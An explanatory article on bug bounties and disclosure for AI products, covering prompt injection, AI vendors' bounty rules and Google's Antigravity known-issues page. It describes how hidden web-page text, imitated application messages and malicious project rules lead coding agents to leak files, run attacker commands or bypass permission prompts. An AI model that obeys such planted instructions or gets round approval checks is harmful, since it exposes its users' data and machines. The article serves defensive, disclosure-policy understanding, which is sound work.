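# Security flaws in AI products: bug bounties, disclosure and the publication of issues not yet fixed

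## What are vulnerability disclosure and bug bounties, and what changes when the product is an AI agent?

Vulnerability disclosure means telling others about a security flaw in a product, usually its maker first and the public later. A bug bounty is a programme that pays outsiders for valid reports of such flaws under published rules. Netscape ran an early one in 1995 for a test version of its web browser, and AI developers now run them for chatbots and coding tools. The usual custom is to tell the public about a flaw only once a fix exists, but some AI developers have published sooner. In November 2025, for example, Google posted a list of known issues for Antigravity, its coding agent, while its engineers were still working on the fixes. Whether early publication helps users more than attackers depends partly on how disclosure ordinarily works and partly on how AI agents differ from the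 software the custom was designed for.

### One report from start to finish

A vulnerability is a weakness that lets someone do what the product's security rules forbid. The rules may be unwritten. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that helps finders and companies handle reports, refers to an "explicit or implicit security policy" in *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*. For example, if one customer of an invoicing program can read another's invoices, the program has a vulnerability, even if its maker never wrote down who may read what.

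Suppose an outside researcher discovers that flaw. She should do the minimum that confirms it, which here means opening one invoice that she has no right to see and copying nothing. That limit and most of the practical advice below come from *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026). The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote this guidance with the US National Security Agency and Japanese, Dutch and British counterparts.

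She then sends the company a private report with a summary, an assessment of the harm and a proof of concept, which is a small demonstration that the flaw is real. CISA suggests that the company reply within two or three business days. It also wants these reports kept out of ordinary customer support, where staff may undervalue them or accidentally disclose them.

The next step is triage, which means checking whether the report is valid, new and serious, and deciding who handles it. Many reports fail at this step. CERT/CC notes that some lack the detail needed to reproduce the problem. Others describe a flaw the company already knows about. When the triage staff judge how serious the invoice flaw is, they should not assume customers have switched on the recommended protective settings.

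The engineers write a fix. In good practice, they let the researcher test it, since she knows best how she triggered the flaw, and they look for the same mistake elsewhere in the program. If a full fix will take a long time, changing settings may protect customers in the meantime.

When the company releases the new version, almost no one is protected at first, because customers still have the flaw until they update. The remediation window is the time between a developer learning of a flaw and users having a fix, so it covers every stage after the report. When customers install the software themselves, the length of the last stage depends on how quickly they update.

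Publication therefore tends to come with the release of the fix, and in CERT/CC's order of stages it comes before installation. The company issues an advisory that describes the flaw, lists the affected versions and tells customers what to do. CERT/CC explains that people install a patch largely because they have heard that something is wrong. A silent fix, which the company leaves out of the release notes, reaches far fewer machines. When CISA acts as go-between under its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process*, it aims to publish at the same time as the company and the reporter.

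CERT/CC also gives the main reason for waiting, which is that announcing a problem without offering any course of action can give attackers an advantage until the problem is fixed. A company that publishes an unfixed flaw has to answer that objection, most obviously by giving users a step they can take immediately.

### Identifiers, scores and embargoes

Most publicly disclosed vulnerabilities get a public identifier called a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), which refers to a single vulnerability. Without one, a hospital's security staff, the software maker and a national agency could easily use three names for the same flaw, or confuse two flaws in the same product. Organisations called CVE Numbering Authorities assign the identifiers, and a large software company is often the authority for its own products. These organisations follow the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority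 (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), whose current version took effect on 25 August 2026.

One such authority, the Erlang Ecosystem Foundation, applies a test with four conditions: the flaw exists in a released product, an attacker can realistically trigger it, the result harms confidentiality, integrity or availability (someone reads, alters or blocks what they should not), and the flaw breaks a security property that the system is supposed to enforce. The last condition is easy to apply to invoices and much harder to apply to an agent whose job is to act on text. AI products can receive CVE identifiers. Members of the CVE Board, discussing the 2024 revision of the rules on the podcast We Speak CVE, described assignment as neutral between technologies, including cloud services and AI.

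A CVE record can also include a severity score, usually from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The score runs from 0 to 10 and is based on ratings of how an attacker could exploit the flaw and how much damage would follow. It describes the flaw in general, so a particular company can't rely on it to decide what to repair first. For that decision, CISA recommends a separate method, Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization.

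CISA wants companies to publish the CVE record promptly once they have confirmed and mitigated the flaw. If companies wait until then, a defender who watches only CVE records won't learn of the flaw for most of the remediation window.

During that period, those who know of the flaw often agree to keep it secret until a set date, an arrangement called an embargo. In CERT/CC's experience, leaks become more likely as more parties are involved and the wait gets longer. A long embargo does not necessarily lower the risk either, since an attacker may find the same flaw independently. Evidence that attackers are already using the flaw is a strong reason to publish sooner.

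### Full disclosure, coordinated disclosure and secrecy

Full disclosure means publishing the details of a flaw as early as possible, whether or not it has a fix. The security writer Bruce Schneier made the case for it in January 2007 in *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a 'Damned Good Idea'*. He argued that people who favour secrecy wrongly assume that attackers cannot discover flaws on their own and that companies will spend time and money on flaws that nobody else knows about.

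Schneier rejects the second for an economic reason. When software leaks data, most of the damage falls on the customer, so a flaw costs its maker very little until it becomes public and embarrasses the company. In his account, researchers at first sent companies the details privately, and the companies ignored them or threatened to sue. Researchers then announced that a flaw existed but held back the details, and companies called it theoretical. Companies started to fix their products routinely only when researchers published everything.

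In coordinated disclosure, the finder reports a flaw privately and publishes it after a fix or an agreed time. On this account, the practice is a by-product of full disclosure. The threat of publication pressures vendors to fix flaws nearly as much as publication does, and it exposes users to less danger. Schneier approved of coordinated disclosure, but considered it a good idea "only as long as full disclosure is the threat." He conceded that under full disclosure criminals learn of a flaw when everyone else does, unless they knew already, but he judged that the benefits usually far outweigh this.

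The essay contains no figures, and its claim that full disclosure is the only reason companies routinely patch looks too strong now that many pay for reports. Its point about the threat of publication has held up better. In *Binding Operational Directive 20-01* (2020), an order to US federal agencies, CISA warned that a reporter who gets no useful answer may go public to force a repair. CISA also barred the agencies from restricting what reporters publish, except to request a reasonable, limited time to respond. People disagree about how long that time should be.

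Defenders of coordinated disclosure argue that most users cannot repair software, so until a patch or workaround exists, the details of a flaw help attackers more than users. Coordinated disclosure is now the norm. It was previously called "responsible disclosure", but Microsoft later asked people to say "coordinated" instead.

Indefinite secrecy has fewer open defenders. Companies may want it to protect trade secrets or avoid bad press, and some finders choose it hoping that nobody malicious will find the same flaw, according to CERT/CC's *Disclosure Choices*. Public arguments for secrecy have mostly been attacks on publication. Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response centre, called publishing flaws "information anarchy" and wanted researchers to stop arming attackers, according to Schneier's hostile account of his essay in *Bug secrecy vs. full disclosure* (2001). Marcus Ranum,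 who debated Schneier in 2007, held that disclosure was a marketing ploy that had produced a "grey-market economy in exploits", according to smcalearney's summary on the Bugtraq mailing list, *seeking comments on disclosure articles* (2007).

Much of the disagreement over disclosure depends on how often two people independently find the same flaw. Keeping a flaw secret protects users if rediscovery is rare, but mostly protects the company if it is common. CERT/CC points out that it is hard to judge how well secrecy has worked because the flaws that stayed secret are, by definition, unknown to the public.

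Limited disclosure is a middle course in which the publisher tells users enough to protect themselves but withholds the proof of concept, to slow attackers down until a fix is out. A developer that lists its own unfixed issues without attack steps is doing something close to this. Developers sometimes disclose security flaws in full, and many open-source projects discuss them in public from the start so that more people can check the proposed fix.

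### A policy without payment, and a bounty

A vulnerability disclosure policy is a public page where an organisation explains how to report a flaw, which systems outsiders may test and how, and what response they can expect. It normally includes a safe harbour, which is a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules. The organisation does not have to pay for reports. CISA required US agencies to publish such policies and suggested that the agencies state plainly that they will not pay reporters.

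A bug bounty adds payment to vulnerability disclosure and usually narrows the range of reports accepted. The organisation pays for valid findings within a scope, which is the set of products and kinds of flaw the programme covers. Payment attracts people who would not otherwise have looked for flaws, but it also attracts weak reports, which someone still has to triage. Older estimates for HackerOne, the largest company that runs bounties for other organisations, put the share of invalid reports at 50 to 70 per cent.

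A company may exclude a kind of flaw from its bounty because it already knows about it or because the reports would overwhelm its staff. Such a flaw can still be dangerous, and may still be worth reporting under the company's unpaid disclosure policy. Some bounties also pay only researchers who sign a non-disclosure agreement, which can keep a flaw secret permanently. CISA advises companies against such blanket restrictions and tells them to check that any outside bounty service they hire does not impose them.

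### AI agents and indirect prompt injection

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it read files, browse the web, run commands or change other systems. Unlike a chatbot without tools, which can only produce text, an agent can act on what it reads, including content written by strangers.

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a web page about hiking trails. The page's author has hidden an instruction in white text on a white background to send a file from the user's computer to an outside address. The agent reads the hidden text along with the rest of the page. If it treats the instruction as part of its task and can access and send the file, it does so, and the user still sees a summary of hiking trails.

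This is indirect prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions hidden in material it reads, against its user's interest. Here, the result is data exfiltration, meaning that private data is sent to someone who should not have it. The page's author never directly accessed the user's computer or account.

Prompt injection resembles an older attack, SQL injection. SQL is a language for querying databases, and for years attackers could enter database commands into the forms of badly written websites and have the database run them. Programmers found a complete remedy in the parameterised query, which sends the visitor's text to the database separately from the command, so that the database never executes it. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language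 models have no equivalent separation. A model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and a stranger's web page as one run of text and predicts what comes next, with no internal boundary between commands and data.

David C concludes from how current models work that a full remedy may never arrive. His advice doesn't depend on that forecast. He says designers should assume that an attacker can make the model call any tool it has, and ask how bad the worst result would be.

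### Four differences from ordinary software

**An agent's behaviour varies from run to run.** A model assigns probabilities to the possible next pieces of text, and most products choose among them partly at random, so an agent reading the same page can leak data on one attempt and write a harmless summary on the next. The invoice flaw works every time, but suppose the hidden line on the hiking page works in one run out of ten. An engineer who tries it five times has a 59 per cent chance (0.9 to the fifth power) of seeing nothing, and may reject a correct report as impossible to reproduce. A useful report about an agent needs to include the number of attempts and successes, and the model version.

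**A fix may only lower an attack's success rate.** Developers can train a model to give its own instructions priority, mark outside text as data, or run a detector over it. David C regards all of these as ways to reduce the risk, and he is wary of filters that block known attack phrases because an attacker can reword a phrase endlessly. If each run succeeds with probability *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If a fix cuts *p* from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, the attacker still has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred runs. When a fix is only partial, it is unclear when the remediation window closed.

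Some weaknesses in agents can be fixed completely, because the fix can sit outside the model. If ordinary code blocks every transfer to an unapproved address, the file can't leave by that route, whatever the model outputs. David C puts more trust in limits of this sort, and likes a simple rule from an exchange between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model handles text from some party, it should have only that party's privileges. An agent restricted in this way can do less.

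**One weakness may exist in many products.** Several companies may build agents on the same model, and hidden text that misleads one agent may mislead the others. Ordinary software products also share components, and CERT/CC describes how a flaw in one component forces many companies to coordinate. But those companies can replace the faulty component with a corrected version, whereas a company that uses another developer's model usually cannot retrain it and has to wait for the developer or add its own safeguards. The damage also varies by product, because it depends on the tools each company has attached. A finder who wants to report privately may have to tell a dozen companies, and an embargo shared that widely tends to leak.

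**A cloud service can change without its users noticing.** When the model runs on the developer's computers, the developer both makes the fix and installs it. CERT/CC allows for this double role in cloud services generally, so it isn't unique to AI. It can make remediation much faster because nobody has to wait for customers to update. It also removes the usual argument against silent fixes, which is that customers won't install an update they haven't heard about. But customers still have reasons to be told. Someone whose agent read untrusted pages last month needs to know that a weakness existed then so they can check whether files went missing. A later change to the model could also bring the weakness back without users noticing.

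## How do AI developers run their bug bounty programmes?

Large AI developers mostly run separate bounty programmes for security and safety. The security programme pays for flaws in code and infrastructure, such as one that lets someone read another user's chats. The safety programme pays for ways to misuse a model or turn an agent against its user, and is often open only to researchers the developer has approved. OpenAI's top security rewards now reach six figures. Several other organisations have reduced or stopped payments because they received so many AI-written reports.

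### What the security programmes pay for

OpenAI opened its security bounty in April 2023 on Bugcrowd, a company that handles reports for other organisations. OpenAI offered $200 for a low-severity flaw and up to $20,000 for an exceptional one. In March 2025, OpenAI announced in *Security on the path to AGI* that it was raising the maximum to $100,000.

On 2 November 2026 OpenAI raised most of its bug bounty awards. The midpoints of its ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*. A critical flaw in ChatGPT, the coding agent Codex or the API platform (the service through which other companies use OpenAI's models) can now earn a base award of $30,000. The maximum for exceptional critical findings is still $100,000, but new bonuses can lift the total to about $172,000.

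Punto Informatico's *OpenAI aumenta i premi per la scoperta delle vulnerabilità* gives the calculation behind that last figure. Suppose a researcher finds an exceptional flaw in ChatGPT, such as one that exposes users' messages, and earns the full $100,000 base. OpenAI multiplies this by 1.30 because the feature is recent and by 1.15 because the report is of high quality, which brings the award to $149,500. The researcher is also in the highest of five loyalty tiers, which raises the total to $171,925, so the loyalty multiplier must therefore be 1.15 as well. Because the bonuses are multiplied, they add about 72 per cent to the base, compared with 60 per cent if they were summed.

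OpenAI's other example is an attack that takes over a ChatGPT account after a single click. Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT* reports that the reward for it rises from $6,500 to $51,577. Applying the same three multipliers to a base of $30,000 gives that sum to within fifty cents. If the lowest loyalty tier adds nothing, a newcomer with an equally good report on an older feature would get about $34,500, which is still more than five times the old reward.

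OpenAI gave both examples as illustrations and has not said that it paid either sum. Researchers at Parameter Labs received a much smaller sum, $5,000, for a flaw that let them read private chats. Punto Informatico considered OpenAI's old rewards low compared with its competitors'. OpenAI is applying the new ranges to reports still awaiting an award, and will pay the difference on bounties from the 30 days before the announcement.

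Anthropic runs its bounty on HackerOne. On 7 May 2026 it closed its separate unpaid disclosure programme and told reporters to send all security reports to the bounty (Anthropic 2026). The policy it posted the same day covers infrastructure and code. Anthropic pays only the first person to report a flaw, and pays once for several flaws with the same underlying cause. If a report only leads Anthropic to describe a risk in its documentation, the reporter may get $100.

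OpenAI pays a bonus for flaws in new features, while Anthropic counts anything in research preview or beta as "non-core" for its first month, which ranks it below the main products. This gives Anthropic's engineers time to fix the obvious mistakes before the company pays outsiders full price for finding them, but it also gives researchers less reason to look at a new agent during the weeks when it is probably least secure.

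The two companies' exclusions also differ. Anthropic does not normally reward reports about denial of service, social engineering, hijacked software dependencies or account takeovers, whereas OpenAI used an account takeover as an example when advertising its higher rewards. Anthropic's account takeover exclusion may cover only attacks on real people's accounts, since its rules forbid those anyway, and it keeps discretion over every exclusion. A researcher who finds a one-click takeover using a test account would still do well to ask Anthropic first.

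Google has paid for reports of flaws in its generative AI products since October 2023. In the first year it received over 140 reports and paid out more than $50,000, according to Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*. About one report in six led a product team to change something, which was similar to the rate across Google's other bounties at the time. If Google paid only for the AI reports that led to changes, the average award was roughly $2,000.

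Microsoft publishes a separate severity table for flaws in systems that use machine learning. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Woods and Li, 2025), a study of vendors' policies, found that Microsoft revised the AI parts of its bounty rules more often than any other company in the study. Most of the revisions concerned how Microsoft assesses reports and how much it pays for them. For one class of attack, in which small changes to an input mislead a model, Microsoft requires the same input to produce the unexpected output every time, a standard that many attacks on agents would not meet.

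Rules on publication range from permissive to very strict. Google asks researchers for reasonable notice before they publish, and it will publish most reports that earn $10,000 or more, starting with those submitted in December 2026. Anthropic says it supports researchers' right to publish but asks them not to reveal even the existence of a flaw until it has given written confirmation. It sets no deadline of its own for that confirmation and refers researchers to HackerOne's general guidelines. It also promises never to stop a researcher from reporting a similar flaw to another company, which is useful when several agents share a weakness.

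### Why jailbreaks have separate programmes

A jailbreak is user input that makes a model produce output its developer has trained or set it to refuse. From the beginning, OpenAI's bug bounty excluded jailbreaks and other model safety issues. TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws* quotes OpenAI's explanation that these issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed."

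One reason not to pay for every jailbreak is financial. When a programmer corrects a faulty access check, the company pays once and the flaw is gone. A jailbreak usually has many variants, and training the model against one may leave the others working. Michael Sellitto, then Anthropic's head of global affairs, told Axios in *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) that people broadly accept that every deployed model is jailbreakable to some extent. A company that paid for each new wording would repeatedly pay to learn that its model can be jailbroken.

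Google gives another reason, according to Piao and colleagues, which is that a jailbreak affects only the session of the user who attempts it, so nobody else loses data. This is convincing when a user gets a chatbot to swear, but much less so when the forbidden answer would help someone make a pathogen, because the people at risk are outside the conversation.

Developers handle those cases in private programmes, where they look for universal jailbreaks. A universal jailbreak is a single method that defeats a model's safeguards across a whole set of forbidden questions, so it reveals a general weakness. OpenAI (2026) made its biology programme permanent in July 2026 and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak from $25,000 to $50,000, which is more than the base award for a critical flaw in ChatGPT.

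Anthropic's model safety bug bounty covers models with its ASL-3 protections, the stricter safeguards it uses where a model might help someone build chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) lists testing whether the company's own monitoring detects the attacks as one of its aims. The programme also gives people a legitimate place to report jailbreaks already circulating in public.

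Researchers must apply to both programmes and sign a non-disclosure agreement. CISA's advice against such blanket agreements assumes that the company can fix the flaw and then describe it. Publishing a universal jailbreak for biology could let anyone who reads it get dangerous answers, and the method might keep working against other models. But the secrecy also prevents outsiders from knowing how many such jailbreaks the programmes have found, or how long each one kept working.

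### OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty

Agent hijacking fits badly into this division. It looks like a model safety issue because it is caused by the model's tendency to follow instructions in whatever it reads, but it may also look like a security flaw because it can result in stolen files. OpenAI (2026) opened a public Safety Bug Bounty for such cases on 25 March 2026. The programme accepts reports that do not meet the criteria for a security vulnerability. Staff from the safety and security programmes triage the reports together and may move them between the two programmes.

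The first category in OpenAI's programme covers text from an attacker that reliably hijacks a victim's agent and makes it do something harmful or leak the user's sensitive information. OpenAI also accepts reports of its agents performing forbidden actions on its own website at scale, and of other harmful actions if the researcher can show plausible and material harm. Two further categories, which protect OpenAI more than its users, cover model outputs that reveal proprietary information about the model's reasoning, and ways to evade account bans or controls on automation. Flaws that give users access beyond their permissions belong in the separate security programme.

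OpenAI's bug bounty programme does not cover ordinary jailbreaks, such as those that make a model use rude language or return information anyone could find with a search engine. OpenAI directs researchers interested in more serious jailbreaks to its private campaigns.

To qualify for a bounty, a hijack must work at least 50 per cent of the time. This threshold saves triage staff from trying to reproduce effects they may never see, and gives both sides a clear criterion when they disagree about a report. It also excludes a hidden instruction that works one time in ten, even though it will hijack many agents if enough of them read the page.

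The success rate is also hard to measure, because OpenAI's announcement does not set a number of attempts. Suppose an attack works exactly half the time, and a researcher and an OpenAI engineer each try it ten times. Each has a 38 per cent chance of seeing fewer than five successes, so they could easily disagree about whether the report qualifies without either making a mistake. More attempts would help with attacks well above or below the threshold, but an attack right at the threshold would still have about an even chance of landing on either side.

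The safety programme also pays less. Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* puts the maximum at $7,500, for severe and consistently reproducible issues reported with recommended remedies. A conventional flaw that exposed users' messages could earn $100,000 before bonuses, though the two leaks might be identical to the user. Unless OpenAI moves the hijack report to the security programme, a researcher who cares about income has a strong reason to look for conventional flaws instead.

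The difference has some justification. If prompt injection has no complete fix, a very high reward would attract many valid reports about a weakness OpenAI already knows about. But $7,500 seems low for a reliable way to empty somebody's mailbox, because the harm to users doesn't depend on how hard the cause is to fix.

### How 264 AI vendors handle reports

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft are unusual in having detailed rules. Piao and colleagues identified 264 companies from lists of AI products in nine categories published by Gartner, a market research firm. They looked for each company's policy on reporting flaws by checking bounty platforms, search engines and the company's own website. They found no public channel for reporting a flaw, not even an email address, for 96 companies, or 36 per cent. About 40 per cent ran a bounty, and 16 per cent had a reporting policy but paid no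 rewards. The remaining 8 per cent or so gave only a contact address.

The researchers sorted the 168 documents they found into 15 standard elements, such as scope, safe harbour and rewards. In the whole sample, 48 companies (18 per cent) explicitly mentioned AI flaws. The researchers divided the relevant text from those companies into 422 passages and labelled each by theme. Two of them independently labelled the same 100 passages. Their Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.816 out of a maximum of 1, so their labels were fairly reliable. One researcher labelled the rest.

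The policies agreed most about flaws defined by the harm done and least about flaws defined by the model's output. The counts below show how many times policies placed each kind of issue in or out of scope.

| Kind of issue | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 |
| Actions without authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
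| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (false statements by the model) | 1 | 6 |

These numbers are small because most policies list only a few AI issues. Still, it is fairly clear that a company can much more easily refuse a report titled "prompt injection", which may meet an exclusion, than one that shows a customer reading another's data through the same injection. When companies gave reasons for an exclusion, they most often said that the report showed too little impact or that the model was behaving as expected. Five cited poor reproducibility.

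Of the 33 bounties with public rewards for AI flaws, 20 used the same scale as for conventional flaws, nine paid more than for most conventional flaws of similar severity, and four paid less. None paid more for an AI flaw than for the worst conventional flaw.

Piao and colleagues class 46 vendors as proactive, 115 as silent and 103 as restrictive. Proactive vendors state which AI reports they want or at least offer a separate channel for them. Silent vendors accept security reports but give no guidance about AI.

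The last label is a little misleading, because only seven of the 103 refuse AI reports outright and the other 96 have no reporting channel for anything. The figures also cover only written policies, and companies may accept more in practice. For example, the policy of Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, did not mention AI flaws, but Cursor had fixed one in which a prompt injection led its agent to run an attacker's code. The researchers also could not see inside private bounties.

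The study's record of policy changes ends in August 2025, and OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty now pays for some AI issues. Piao and colleagues had listed OpenAI among eight vendors that took such issues through an unpaid side channel. The lack of any reporting channel at other companies may have lasted longer, because many of them are probably young and small. That lack is a serious obstacle for a researcher who finds that one hidden instruction misleads agents from a dozen makers. On these figures, four or five of those makers would have no public address for the report.

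### What AI-written reports have done to triage

Language models have made it easy to produce text that looks like a vulnerability report. Google now receives 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023, and the average report is three times as long, according to Google's *Expanding Transparency*. If duplicates have lengthened as much as other reports, Google's staff receive about 45 times as much duplicate text. Google gives no figure for total submissions, so the proportion of reports that are duplicates may have grown much less than the number of duplicates.

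Bug bounty programmes have long received weak reports, but they now receive more of them, and the bad ones take longer to recognise. An engineer can quickly reject a vague three-line message, but she can spend hours on a long, fluent account of a flaw that does not exist, because she has to try to reproduce it before she can be sure.

The rise in AI-generated reports affected volunteers first. The maintainers of curl, a free data-transfer tool that much other software depends on, ended their bounty at the end of January 2026. Their lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wanted to "reduce the noise", and the project had once received seven AI-generated submissions in sixteen hours, according to ITPro's *This pause is due to a significant rise in automated submissions*. The project still accepts reports, but it does not pay for them or help researchers get paid for curl flaws by anyone else.

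Ending payments does not necessarily stop excess reports. The Linux kernel's security list had the same problem in May 2026, when Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, called the list "almost entirely unmanageable". TechRadar's *Google benches open source bug bounty program* quotes his explanation that different people were finding the same things with the same tools. Members of the list were spending their time forwarding messages and telling people that a flaw had already been fixed weeks earlier.

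His remark suggests that different people now often find the same flaw independently when a popular AI tool can detect it. This is relevant to the old dispute about secrecy because attackers can run the same tool. The evidence is weaker for subtle flaws that take an expert weeks to find, and some of the duplicates concerned flaws that were already public.

Keverenge (2026), in *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*, recalls that Google warned in March 2026 about a surge of AI-generated reports, some describing hallucinated bugs. On 1 October Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through its open-source bounty, saying that the great majority of the automated submissions were invalid. It still accepts reports about the supply chain of its open-source projects, meaning the systems that build and distribute the code, and is still handling reports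 that arrived before the pause. It pointed researchers to its other bounties and to a programme that rewards patches. TechRadar reported that the pause would last until the end of the year, but Google has committed only to an update in the first quarter of 2027.

The same tools also find real flaws, sometimes before outsiders do. TechRadar reports that Microsoft fixed 79 flaws in its March 2026 monthly update and 966 in September's, and links the increase to Microsoft's use of AI models. A company that scans its own code this way will already know about many of the flaws that outsiders report. More reports will therefore be duplicates, which will disappoint researchers whose findings were correct.

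### Paying less, paying more and limiting who may report

In July 2026, GitHub, which hosts software projects and sells an AI coding assistant, cut its public bug bounty payouts by at least half. At the same time, it created a permanent invitation-only tier for researchers with a good record (The Hacker News, *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier*, 2026).

| Severity | Public reward before | Public reward now | Invited researchers |
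|---|---|---|---|
| Low | $617–$2,000 | $250 | $1,000 |
| Medium | $4,000–$10,000 | $2,000 | $7,500 |
| High | $10,000–$20,000 | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Critical | $20,000–$30,000 or more | $10,000 | $30,000 or more |

A researcher can qualify for the higher tier with one critical finding, two high, four medium or seven low. GitHub also began to use HackerOne's Signal requirement, which limits how many reports a person can submit until they have a record of good ones. Newcomers to GitHub's programme can submit up to four reports.

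The limit on submissions probably does more to reduce bulk reporting than the cut in rewards. A person gains on average from submitting a report when *qR* > *c*, where *q* is the chance that the report earns a reward, *R* is the reward and *c* is the cost of producing the report. A careful researcher who spends $1,000 worth of time on a medium-severity report needs a 25 per cent chance of success to break even at the old minimum of $4,000, and a 50 per cent chance at $2,000. Someone who generates reports automatically for $5 each, with a 1 per cent chance of success, expects $40 a report at the old rate and $20 at the new one, so he still profits from submitting them.

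So a lower reward alone discourages the careful researcher rather than the bulk reporter. A limit of four submissions leaves the bulk reporter with an expected $80 in total and barely reduces the careful researcher's earnings. The numbers are invented, but the result holds whenever automated reports are very cheap to produce. GitHub's invited tier then restores most of what the careful researcher lost, provided she can get in. Skilled newcomers earn less because they have to prove themselves at the lower rates.

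Another approach is to raise *c* for everyone by demanding proof. Anthropic requires a working proof of concept and may close theoretical reports written by AI as "Not Applicable". Researchers may use AI as long as they have validated the flaw themselves. OpenAI's 15 per cent bonus for report quality also encourages proof, since a reliable demonstration helps its engineers isolate the flaw. Clubic notes that OpenAI did not present its higher rewards as a response to AI-written reports. The higher rewards may even attract more of these reports.

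### How a list of known issues can reduce duplicates

Outside researchers usually can't see which flaws a company already knows about. A researcher may spend a week on a report and then learn that someone else reported the same flaw a month earlier. The company's staff also lose the time they spend triaging the duplicate.

A public list of known issues can prevent some of this. If a flaw is on the list, *q* is close to zero, and a researcher who checks the list has no financial reason to report it. If she reports it anyway, staff can close the report by pointing to the entry, and she can see that they didn't rely on a private record that the company might have misread or invented. Google's list for Antigravity can serve this purpose, among others.

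Anthropic tells researchers in its policy that it has a project under way to fix a whole class of flaws in Claude Code, its coding agent. These flaws let a command bypass the approval prompt and run without the user's permission. Researchers may still report them, but Anthropic will probably close a report as a duplicate if the project is going to fix the flaw.

The notice's entry "Bypasses of the permission prompt" is so broad that it could cover dozens of separate mistakes in the code, including some that no one at Anthropic has noticed. A researcher who finds a new one can't easily check whether the planned fix would have caught it, and the company that decides this would have to pay for the report if the answer were no. Researchers who expect to lose such arguments may not report what they find. A narrower entry avoids this problem, but it helps attackers more and screens out fewer reports.

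Lists of known or ineligible issues also reduce unwanted reports only if reporters read them. GitHub publishes a list of findings that do not qualify for a reward but still receives reports of them, according to Help Net Security's *GitHub revamps bug bounty program with new VIP tier, payout changes* (2026). People who submit reports in bulk have little reason to check, since they lose almost nothing when a report is rejected. A company could have software compare each new report with the list before a person sees it, although a crude comparison would discard some new flaws that resemble old ones. Google wants its published reports to teach AI agents as well as people to hunt for bugs, and an agent that checked a list of known issues before writing a report could avoid reporting them again.

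## What did Google publish about Antigravity before it was fixed?

Within two days of launching Antigravity, Google had published a page listing a weakness in it, and soon added a second. An attacker could use indirect prompt injection to make the agent leak the user's files or run commands on the user's computer. Google said it was working on fixes and would not pay for further reports of either problem. By 25 November 2025, a week after the launch, at least five outside researchers or teams had published flaws they had found. Google had initially rejected reports from two of them by pointing to the page, although the page did not clearly cover what they had found.

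### The first three days

Google launched Antigravity on 18 November. Google (2025) described it as a development platform whose agents plan, carry out and check whole tasks using a code editor, a web browser and the terminal, where programmers type commands. The recommended settings let the model decide when a plan or command needed the user's approval.

Google warned users in general terms. Its terms of use stated that "Antigravity is known to have certain security limitations" and named data exfiltration and unauthorised code execution among the risks, according to Dataconomy's *Antigravity runs out of credits so fast developers are quitting immediately* (2025). New users also saw a warning about data exfiltration when they first opened the program.

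Adam Swanda found a more specific problem on launch day and described it in *Indirect Prompt Injection in AI IDEs* (deadbits, 2025). Antigravity marked some messages to the model as coming from the application, and the model had instructions to follow these strictly without mentioning them to the user. Swanda found that a web page could imitate such a message. His attack worked every time with the imitation and less often without it. He reported the flaw on 19 November. Google answered the next day that this was "Intended Behavior" and linked to a known issue.

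That link is the earliest dated evidence of the page. Security researcher Johann Rehberger wrote in Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE* that Google started documenting the issues publicly after researchers began reporting them on the Tuesday of the launch. If so, the page went up between 18 and 20 November. The outside reports may have prompted Google to publish the page, but Google may already have known about the issues, because the terms of use named the same two risks by 20 November at the latest.

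Mindgard, an AI security company, also reported a flaw on 19 November. Programmers often download projects written by strangers, and Mindgard found that a malicious project could contain rules that made the agent alter a settings file shared by all projects. Antigravity then ran the attacker's command at every launch, even with no project open. Uninstalling Antigravity did not remove the altered file, so the user had to find and delete it. Antigravity asked users whether they trusted a project's authors, but the agent never finished loading if they answered no.

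On 21 November Google closed the report as "Won't Fix (Intended Behavior)", according to Mindgard's *Forced Descent* (2025). In the accompanying message, Google gave a different reason, saying it already knew about the issue, and linked to the list. Mindgard objected, and Google reopened the report the same day.

These answers are hard to reconcile, since a company has no obvious reason to fix behaviour it intends. The status may be the standard label in Google's tracking system for reports it doesn't pursue. But a finder could reasonably take "intended" to mean the flaw would stay and "known" to mean a fix was coming. Researchers and developers also disagree about whether expected behaviour can be a vulnerability.

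### What the two entries covered

Google put the page in the invalid reports section of its bug hunters' website. Each entry had a scope, a description and an impact, and Mindgard quoted both entries.

In the entry on data exfiltration, Google warned of indirect prompt injection through source code or anything else the agent processed. It described the agent as cautious about opening sensitive files but added that "there's no enforcement", so their protection depended largely on the model's behaviour. The entry originally covered leaks through Markdown, a simple text format that can include images from the web. Displaying such an image makes the editor send a request to an outside server, and that request can carry private data.

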